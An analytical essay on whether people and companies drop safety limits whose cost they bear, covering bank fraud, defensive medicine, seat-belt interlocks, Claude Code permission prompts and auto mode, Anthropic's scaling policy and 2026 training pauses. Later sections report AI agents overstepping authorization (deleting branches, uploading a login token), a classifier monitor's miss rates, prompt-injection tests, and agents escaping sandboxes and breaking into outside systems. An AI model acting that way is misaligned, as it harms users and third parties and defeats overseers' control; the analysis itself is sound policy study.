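British banks were also slow to fix known weaknesses. Thieves in Winchester watched people type their codes, picked up discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. Someone had already used the same trick in New York, and Anderson thought British banks should have learned from it. The bank that suffered most in the Winchester case didn't stop printing full account numbers until mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television.

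Anderson later extended the comparison to Norway and the Netherlands in *Why Information Security is Hard*. Customers there also had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks in all three countries became careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to take notice. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

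This is hard to explain by cost alone, because leaving some digits off a receipt costs about the same in Winchester as in New York. The two places differed in who lost money when the bank failed to take the precaution, or in our terms, in the size of *L*.

The main rival explanation is technology. Italy had the worst card forgery, with losses of almost 0.5% of the money passing through its cash machines. Anderson attributed this partly to machines that worked offline, which let accomplices use a dozen copies of one card at once. Differences in equipment might also explain some of the gap between Britain and America, although Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, describes the two countries' banks as technologically quite similar. Anderson's evidence may also be skewed towards failures, because he drew on statements from customers who had hired him as an expert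 in their suits against British banks, and on interviews with former bank staff and criminals.

Comparing how the same banks respond to two kinds of criminal website avoids most differences between countries. According to the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *The Bank Fraud Resource Page*, banks quickly remove phishing sites that mention them by name but ignore sites that recruit "mules", people who pass on stolen money, because it is hard to tell which bank will be affected. Getting either kind of site taken down is similar work, and the banks do it when they can see that the loss will be their own.

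Moore updated the argument using crimes that Americans reported to the FBI. He sorted them by whether banks and other intermediaries usually have to cover the loss.

| | Intermediaries usually liable | Intermediaries usually not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Card fraud, identity theft, phishing | Investment fraud, fake invoices, romance scams |
| Reports in 2023 | 383,000 | 300,000 |
| Losses in 2021 | $0.9 billion | $6.7 billion |
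| Losses in 2023 | $0.6 billion | $11.5 billion |

Liability may not explain most of this very large difference. Investment fraud and fake business invoices make up about two-thirds of the 2023 losses in the right-hand column, and such crimes would involve large sums whoever was liable. People whose bank has refunded them may also have less reason to report a loss to the FBI, and Moore chose the categories himself. The trend is more suggestive than the totals, since losses fell where intermediaries were liable and rose by about 70% where they were not. Moore thinks criminals have moved towards crimes that banks work less hard to prevent.

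Even when liability makes an institution act, the institution may not be trying to protect anyone. Anderson observed in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems serve to shed liability at least as much as to reduce risk. Banks used them to pass losses on to customers.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or treatment mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. Insurers and taxpayers cover most of the bill, while the patient gives up time and bears any risk from the procedure. Defensive medicine is a useful case for checking the pattern because many American states have changed their malpractice laws, and a cap on damages reduces *L* without changing the cost of a heart scan.

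In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program, who had serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. They compared states that had reduced doctors' liability with states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced the pressure on doctors lowered medical spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been providing a good deal of care that did little for patients because they feared lawsuits.

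Later studies suggest the effect is smaller and less general. In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office applied the same methods to a wider range of illnesses and found no evidence that limits on liability reduced spending. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman examined a later wave of damage caps in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (2017). They found no significant change in Medicare's hospital spending and about 4% higher spending on doctors' services.

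Damage caps only reduce a doctor's liability, however. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied a setting that removes it in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (2019). American service members on active duty cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, while their families can. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity lowered spending on hospital stays by 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

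These studies suggest that liability keeps some costly precautions in place, but they do not support a large effect across all of medicine. The best rival explanation for the other precautions is how doctors are paid. Many American doctors earn more when they do more, so they can keep ordering an extra test after the legal threat that first encouraged it is gone. Under our rule, such a doctor bears a negative share of the cost. Who pays still matters in that case, but changing liability law would do little to reduce the extra testing.

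### The seat-belt interlock

The seat-belt interlock fits the cost-bearer prediction worst. From 15 August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required new cars to have a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. The device raised belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study in which observers at 138 sites found 59% of drivers wearing a belt in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, against 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a light and a buzzer. A survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. Belt use then declined as drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it.

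Drivers also complained to Congress. TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported that the volume and vehemence of their letters impressed members of the House, who voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. Congress then passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which barred federal safety standards from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply. The same ban covered buzzers that sounded for longer than eight seconds. The act became law on 27 October 1974, a little over fourteen months after the requirement took effect.

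The regulator replaced the interlock with a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. The reminder was cheaper than the interlock but protected less, so the regulator had abandoned the restriction rather than substituted another for it.

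Neither explanation fits this outcome well. Fastening a belt takes a few seconds, so under the cost-only prediction the interlock should have been fairly unlikely to be abandoned. Under the cost-bearer prediction, drivers should have accepted it if the protection was worth more to them than the trouble. More than 56,000 people had died on American roads the year before. President Gerald Ford still urged everyone to wear a belt when he abolished the interlock (White House, *Statement by the President*, 1974).

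The angry drivers and the people the device protected were largely the same voters, who could have written to Congress to defend it if they had valued the protection. This weakens the argument that the cost-bearer prediction holds for Congress, whose members felt the drivers' anger and gained little when a belt saved a constituent's life.

Perhaps drivers doubted that belts protected them. In a 1978 survey, only a quarter of respondents said they wore a belt all or most of the time, and many of the rest thought belts were dangerous. If *H* means the harm that people *think* a limit prevents, the result makes sense. But as with *w*, the weight for concern about outsiders, this counts as a prediction only if the evidence predates the event. There was one early warning, from a study of rental cars before the rule took effect, in which a third of drivers said they would disconnect such a system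 in their own car.

The best rival explanation is that people resented being forced. Ford called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion", and in the 1978 survey the public preferred automatic protection two to one over any policy that compelled people to buckle up. Our definition of usefulness cost doesn't count this resentment, because it isn't a loss of time, money or features. The Transportation Research Board also blames haste. The regulator had done little testing, and the device would not even let an unbelted driver idle the engine.

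But compulsion alone can't explain why a rule is abandoned, because laws that fine people for not wearing a seat belt have lasted. The way these laws came about does fit the cost-bearer prediction. In 1984 the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic restraints, such as air bags, but said the order might lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear belts by April 1989. The carmakers set up an organization to lobby for belt laws, which would shift the burden from them to drivers. The states missed the target, so the order stood. Even so, belt laws covered 93% of Americans by 1992, and by 2002 observers found that three-quarters of the people they counted were wearing belts.

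## Do users drop limits whose cost they feel themselves?

People who use AI to write software face a choice much like the one drivers faced with the seat-belt interlock. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on someone's computer, can stop before each risky step to ask for permission. The user loses time to these requests but gets much of the protection, and can usually turn them off.

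### What a permission prompt costs and protects

The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code asked for permission by default before every file write and command. A permission prompt shows the user the proposed action, such as deleting a folder, which runs only if the user approves it.

Each answer takes only seconds, but developers may have to give dozens or hundreds a day. They also can't start a long task and walk away, because the agent will soon stop and wait for them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions when it doesn't have to ask about each action.

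The prompts mainly protect the user's own machine and employer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared codebase. In others, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database. The prompts also give outsiders some protection, since a live database may hold customers' records.

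A freelancer working on a personal laptop loses time to the prompts and would also suffer most of the harm they prevent. An employee loses time to the prompts too, but if the database were lost, most of the harm would fall on the employer, even if the employee were blamed or fired. In our rule, *b* is therefore smaller for the employee than for the freelancer.

### How users stopped reading the prompts

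In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users were willing to refuse some things, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, though they may have rejected many of those plans as bad designs rather than as dangers.

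Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of this rise may come from people gradually finding the setting they had wanted all along. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product and leave.

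Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is probably part of the explanation, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns alone. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Such interruptions help keep the work on track but cannot restore a database the agent has already deleted.

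By June 2026, 62% of users had also weakened the prompts in their settings, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. We count such routine bypass as abandonment, and it was widespread before Anthropic changed the default.

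Some users wanted the agent to keep waiting for them. On 1 July, Anthropic released a version that let the agent carry on if nobody answered its question within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, called this a "misfeature".

### A classifier takes over

Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, lets a second AI model review actions in place of the user. In the launch version, the process worked like this:

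1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, ran immediately. So did edits inside the project folder, which the user could review and undo later.
2. A fast filter checked everything else and leaned towards blocking.
3. If the filter objected, the model reasoned about the action at more length and made the final decision.
4. If the model blocked the action, Claude looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it went back to the user.

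This second model, the classifier, receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to get a dangerous action approved.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated it as authorized. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

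On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. To justify the change, Anthropic cited an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen at least 50 prompts.

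Anthropic, which commissioned this comparison, sells a product that becomes more valuable when people can leave it running. The company reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), but productive developers may have been more likely to adopt auto mode.

The testers also lacked one of the main reasons to read a prompt, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad approval could not destroy their own work. If people pay more attention when they would suffer the harm, the 13.6% figure underestimates how well a developer protects a personal laptop, though it may be more accurate for an employee who has little to lose.

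Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems. If other people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if the approval prompts work well.

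### Abandonment or substitution?

The answer depends on what the user was doing before the change.

| Earlier habit | Effect of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped every check | A classifier reviews risky actions | More protection than before |
| Approved nearly everything without reading it | The classifier probably catches more than the user did | Substitution |
| Read each command carefully | A classifier that sometimes misses dangers replaces the user's judgment | Abandonment, unless the user switches back |

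Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully, and advised against replacing careful review of critical systems with it. The approval rate is 97%, so such users are probably a minority, and for most users the change looks like substitution.

Auto mode even restores some protection that users had removed. Many had written rules so broad that almost any command could run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores those rules and sends the commands to the classifier.

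Users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut. But Vonk (2026), who had switched to auto mode by choice in June, pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. The August change was therefore more Anthropic's decision than its users', and the earlier bypassing is better evidence of what users chose.

### Did the cost alone decide it?

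At first sight, the bypassing favours the cost-only prediction. Users abandoned a limit that protected them, apparently because it was a nuisance.

But the cost-bearer rule also lets people drop a limit that protects them, if it takes more of their time than it saves. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day at five seconds each, or about 32 hours over 230 working days. If the developer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the prompts are worth the time only if the agent's dangerous commands would otherwise cause at least about 235 hours of damage a year. As in Herley's calculation for security advice, ignoring the prompts may be reasonable even for someone who would bear all the damage.

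As users tire of the prompts and stop reading them, the prompts prevent less harm, which gives users even more reason to turn them off. The testers' results after 50 prompts fit this pattern.

Both explanations therefore predict what happened, so this case supports the cost-only prediction less than it first seems to. A better test would compare people who bear the same cost but get different protection. If the cost-bearer prediction is right, freelancers should keep the prompts longer than employees whose mistakes mainly hurt an employer. Anthropic's figures of 20% and 40% combine the two groups.

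The nearest available evidence is which limits individual engineers chose to keep. Vorwerck spoke to Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The Gusto engineer who returns to manual checks for live systems said he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and added, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

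Answering a prompt about a message takes about as long as answering one about a test command, so these engineers were considering more than the time each prompt takes. But their choices also fit a broader version of the cost-only prediction, based on total time, because answering a few prompts for rare actions takes much less time than answering one for every action. Anthropic also chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be unusually careful.

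There is less evidence about other agents. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports a comparison of Claude Code's auto mode with the Auto-review and Full Access modes of OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test the agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model in Auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode. None of the 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded.

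Those results measure resistance to attack, not how many Codex users gave up manual approval. They are also weak evidence on whether auto mode is a good substitute for a person, because nobody tested human approvers against the attacks, and only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude's latest models even with their checks off.

Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models provide a little more evidence. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Long tasks need more approvals, so this fits the idea that people give up oversight as it takes more effort. However, another AI model made the estimates, and they don't show that people gave up a rule they had once followed.

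### Companies and their administrators

Large companies offer a more promising test, because an administrator often sets the rules that engineers have to follow. The administrator answers for a leak or a deleted database but does not have to click through the prompts. If people drop restrictions because they bear the burden themselves, administrators will keep protections that engineers would drop.

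The defaults seemed to follow this pattern at first. When auto mode launched on Team plans, an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In August, auto mode became the default for individuals and Team customers but stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider.

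This difference is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose it and already planned to end it within about a month. Anthropic said that administrators needed time to review the change, but Team plans also have administrators and switched in August. The delay may also reflect ordinary caution about changing software that large customers depend on.

The manual default on Amazon's cloud service did not last long either. Classmethod's *Trying auto mode with Claude Code via Amazon Bedrock* reports that sessions there once started in manual mode unless the user had set otherwise. Anthropic's *permission modes* states that auto mode is the starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283, which Anthropic had released by 4 November, less than twelve weeks after the August change.

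The remaining exception fits the cost-bearer prediction better. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. A leak of patient records can bring fines, so *L* is unusually large for them. However, Anthropic gives no reason for the exception, and users in those organizations can still use auto mode.

Nuro's history is stronger evidence. Its engineers hated approving every action, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip the checks. Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a replacement that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when Anthropic released auto mode. The engineers' frustration didn't end the protection, but it led them to look for a less tedious form of it.

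Some administrators also had reason to welcome the change. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. At Gusto, tiresome prompts had been pushing engineers towards skipping permission checks entirely, so an administrator could keep the prompts in the official settings and still lose the protection they provided.

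## Do developers drop limits that cost them and protect outsiders?

A user who turns off permission prompts mostly puts their own files at risk. A developer that stops training a dangerous model, by contrast, loses sales and falls behind its rivals, while most of the people it protects have never been its customers. Our rule predicts abandonment most strongly when the developer bears the loss and outsiders get the protection, as long as no court would make the developer pay for the harm. Promises to pause training come closest to this case. Limits on military use and the training pauses of 2026 are similar, with some complications.

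### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) had in mind disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with an AI model as the direct cause. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. As Anthropic described the system that year, it worked like this:

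1. Anthropic tests its models at regular intervals for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. If a model has such an ability, it needs a stricter level of safeguards.
3. Until those safeguards exist, Anthropic will not deploy the model or train a more powerful one.

The third step is a restriction on training and release. When Anthropic announced its scaling policy, it acknowledged that the policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures. A year later, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

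Anthropic removed the general promise on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
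- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it is far ahead or if every rival is careful, but no longer if it is in a close race with at least one careless rival. A pause would cost it most in that race, because customers could move to the rival that kept going. If Anthropic is far ahead, customers have no equal product to switch to, and if every rival is careful, the rivals bear similar costs. Anthropic therefore dropped its promise only where its share of the cost would be high, much as the cost-bearer rule predicts. But a pause also prevents the least harm when a careless rival carries on, and Anthropic gave this as its reason.

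The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had activated in May 2025. These include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of public safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

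None of this substitutes for a binding limit. Outsiders may learn from a risk report that a model is dangerous, but the report doesn't stop Anthropic from training the next one, and a company can decide against a voluntary pause.

People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. In reply, one commenter on LessWrong quoted an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay", and thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

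Anthropic had also loosened the policy in smaller ways. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed testing. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and called the change minor. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with at about the time Anthropic had to start meeting its requirements.

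### "It wouldn't actually help anyone"

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The US government had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. And a single company might be unable to meet the hardest requirements. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which described that level of security as "currently not possible".

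Anthropic argues more broadly in the policy that if one developer pauses and the others do not, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It says the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

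Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework*, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause weakens OpenAI's commitment to its safeguards but does not remove any of them.

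The companies reply, as Musk reasoned, that the technology is coming with or without them. In our rule, this lowers *H*. If a year's pause would have prevented $1.2 billion of expected harm, but a rival releases an equally dangerous model after two months, the pause prevents only $200 million. If the reply is correct, outsiders lose much less from the broken promise than they seem to.

The reply is strongest for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one chatbot that will provide it. It is weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own system, such as an agent that escapes during training and attacks another company's computers, because a rival's recklessness does not make that agent safer. Every developer can also make the same argument about every other, which sustains the prisoner's dilemma Friedman described. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the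 situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

The cost-only prediction does fairly well here. Anthropic abandoned its promise to halt training, a step that could make an AI company lose its place in the market. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which also burden the developer and protect outsiders, and said it had been able to introduce them "at reasonable costs". Under our rule, the company could also keep the safeguards if it gave some weight to outsiders or feared being blamed for an attack. We have no figure for either, so the difference in cost is the simpler explanation.

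### Three companies and the military

Two days after abandoning its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude. OpenAI and Google had already dropped military limits of their own.

| Company | Earlier limit | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed those words in January 2024 | A ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people |
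| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Removed both promises in February 2025 | A general promise to respect international law and human rights |
| Anthropic | Tighter terms for national security use | Loosened those terms before the 2026 dispute | No lethal autonomous warfare and no mass surveillance of Americans |

All three developers would lose sales by keeping such limits, and the limits protect people an army or government might target. Google made its promises in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. When Google removed them, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

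In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept the term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

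Anthropic stood to lose a $200 million contract. The label also threatened its sales to other businesses, because the government could bar contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Duffy and Eadicicco cited a source who said Anthropic thought that AI was not reliable enough to operate weapons and that no law yet covered its use in mass surveillance.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic's deadline passed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) accepted use for all lawful purposes but named mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons as red lines. The weapons clause applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording in early March against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

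Anthropic's two limits would have applied even to lawful uses, which is why the Pentagon objected to them. The other company's red lines look similar on paper, but a limit that follows existing law barely restricts a customer that intends to obey the law, and it may disappear if the law changes.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the labels in March, saying that the government seemed to be punishing Anthropic for public criticism, as DW reported. On 27 August the California court ruled that the label was unconstitutional retaliation.

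The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the second label while the case continued, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the label by two votes to one.

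The two results are compatible because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers interference by "any person". The Washington judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges pointed to an agency whose researchers had put questions to Claude and been refused, and to a possible Pentagon operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

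On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic was still in court and had not accepted the Pentagon's term.

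The ruling makes such limits more expensive for every developer that sells to the government. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a supply-chain label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials were supporting Anthropic, but the cost-bearer rule also predicts that, if the ruling stands, other developers will become less willing to put their own limits into military contracts.

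### Why Anthropic kept its limits

The contrast shrinks when we compare limits of similar breadth. All three companies loosened broad restrictions on military work. Anthropic refused to drop two narrow ones, which cost it much less than staying out of military work altogether.

The $200 million contract was also only about a twentieth of one percent of the company's recent valuation, which City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* put at about $380 billion. The label could cost much more, but the business did not collapse. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling near $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. A small cost cannot be the whole explanation, because Google also had plenty of other income and still dropped its promises,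 without any public ultimatum.

A change in the leaders' values probably doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on Tuesday but refused the Pentagon on Thursday. The same people ran the company on both days, so their concern for outsiders, our *w*, was presumably the same. The argument that acting alone helps nobody doesn't explain the difference either. It applied at least as well to the military limits, since the Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, and soon did.

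Perhaps Anthropic's leaders objected to taking part in something they thought wrong, regardless of whether others would do it. Many people would refuse to build a weapon even if someone else would build it instead. Our rule counts only the harm that a limit prevents, so it omits this motive. The motive would help explain why Anthropic kept limits on what Claude itself does but gave up a promise meant to reduce total risk.

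Customers put less pressure on developers to drop these limits than most others. Ordinary users had a reason to switch to ChatGPT when Claude had no web search, but hardly any would switch because Claude will not direct a drone. The lost business came from one very large customer and its contractors, so Anthropic's other sales were relatively safe.

Staff may have mattered too. Anthropic's chief executive claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits join because of particular responsible practices, and that rivals take an interest in those practices once they start losing candidates over them. If he is right, a public limit helps the developer recruit, which offsets part of the cost. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise such practices to seem a good cultural fit. The promises Google's employees won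 in 2018 lasted less than seven years, which also suggests that staff pressure fades.

Reputation is harder to assess. Anthropic had just been criticized for weakening its best-known safety promise, and giving in to the Pentagon two days later might have damaged its image as the cautious company far more than either decision alone. AI researchers praised its refusal on social media. But nobody measured the value of that reputation beforehand, so under the strict version of the test, with *w* set to zero, the military limits count against the cost-bearer prediction.

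### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where the company tests it.

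In a later incident, an agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access, reached a public chatbot and caused a leak of users' images. In others, agents gained unauthorized access to government websites. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's wider pause in September came directly after these failures. Anthropic also had incidents and restricted some of its work.

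The table shows how long each measure lasted and where it stood in early December.

| Measure | Start | Length | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it plans to deploy | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | In force by 18 August | Until 28 August | Over |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Not announced | Unclear whether it continues |
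| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | No new date announced | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Announced 31 August | Several weeks for the training | Some tests with internet access also suspended for a time |
| Anthropic delays the first stage of training its next model | November | Six weeks, to January | In force |
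| Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Announced 30 November | Not announced | In force |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused first, rewards a model for achieving a goal. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains that a model can learn to earn the reward without behaving as its developers intended.

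OpenAI voluntarily paused work in September, which we would not expect of a company in a close race if we considered only the competitive disadvantage. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, said that the disadvantage was real and that they had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). In February, Anthropic had declined to promise a pause in the same position.

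OpenAI may have lost less than this suggests, because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted on 11 September that OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to save capacity for existing ones. Pausing training may have freed some computers for paying customers, which would lower the cost of stopping. Neither company has published a figure for what its restraint cost.

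### Lawsuits, investigators or concern?

OpenAI had strong legal reasons to act. The July break-in was easy to trace because the victim and date were known and the agents belonged to OpenAI. A second break-in after a public warning would have been much harder to defend in court, so *L* was probably large. The image leak also hurt users, whose trust OpenAI needs.

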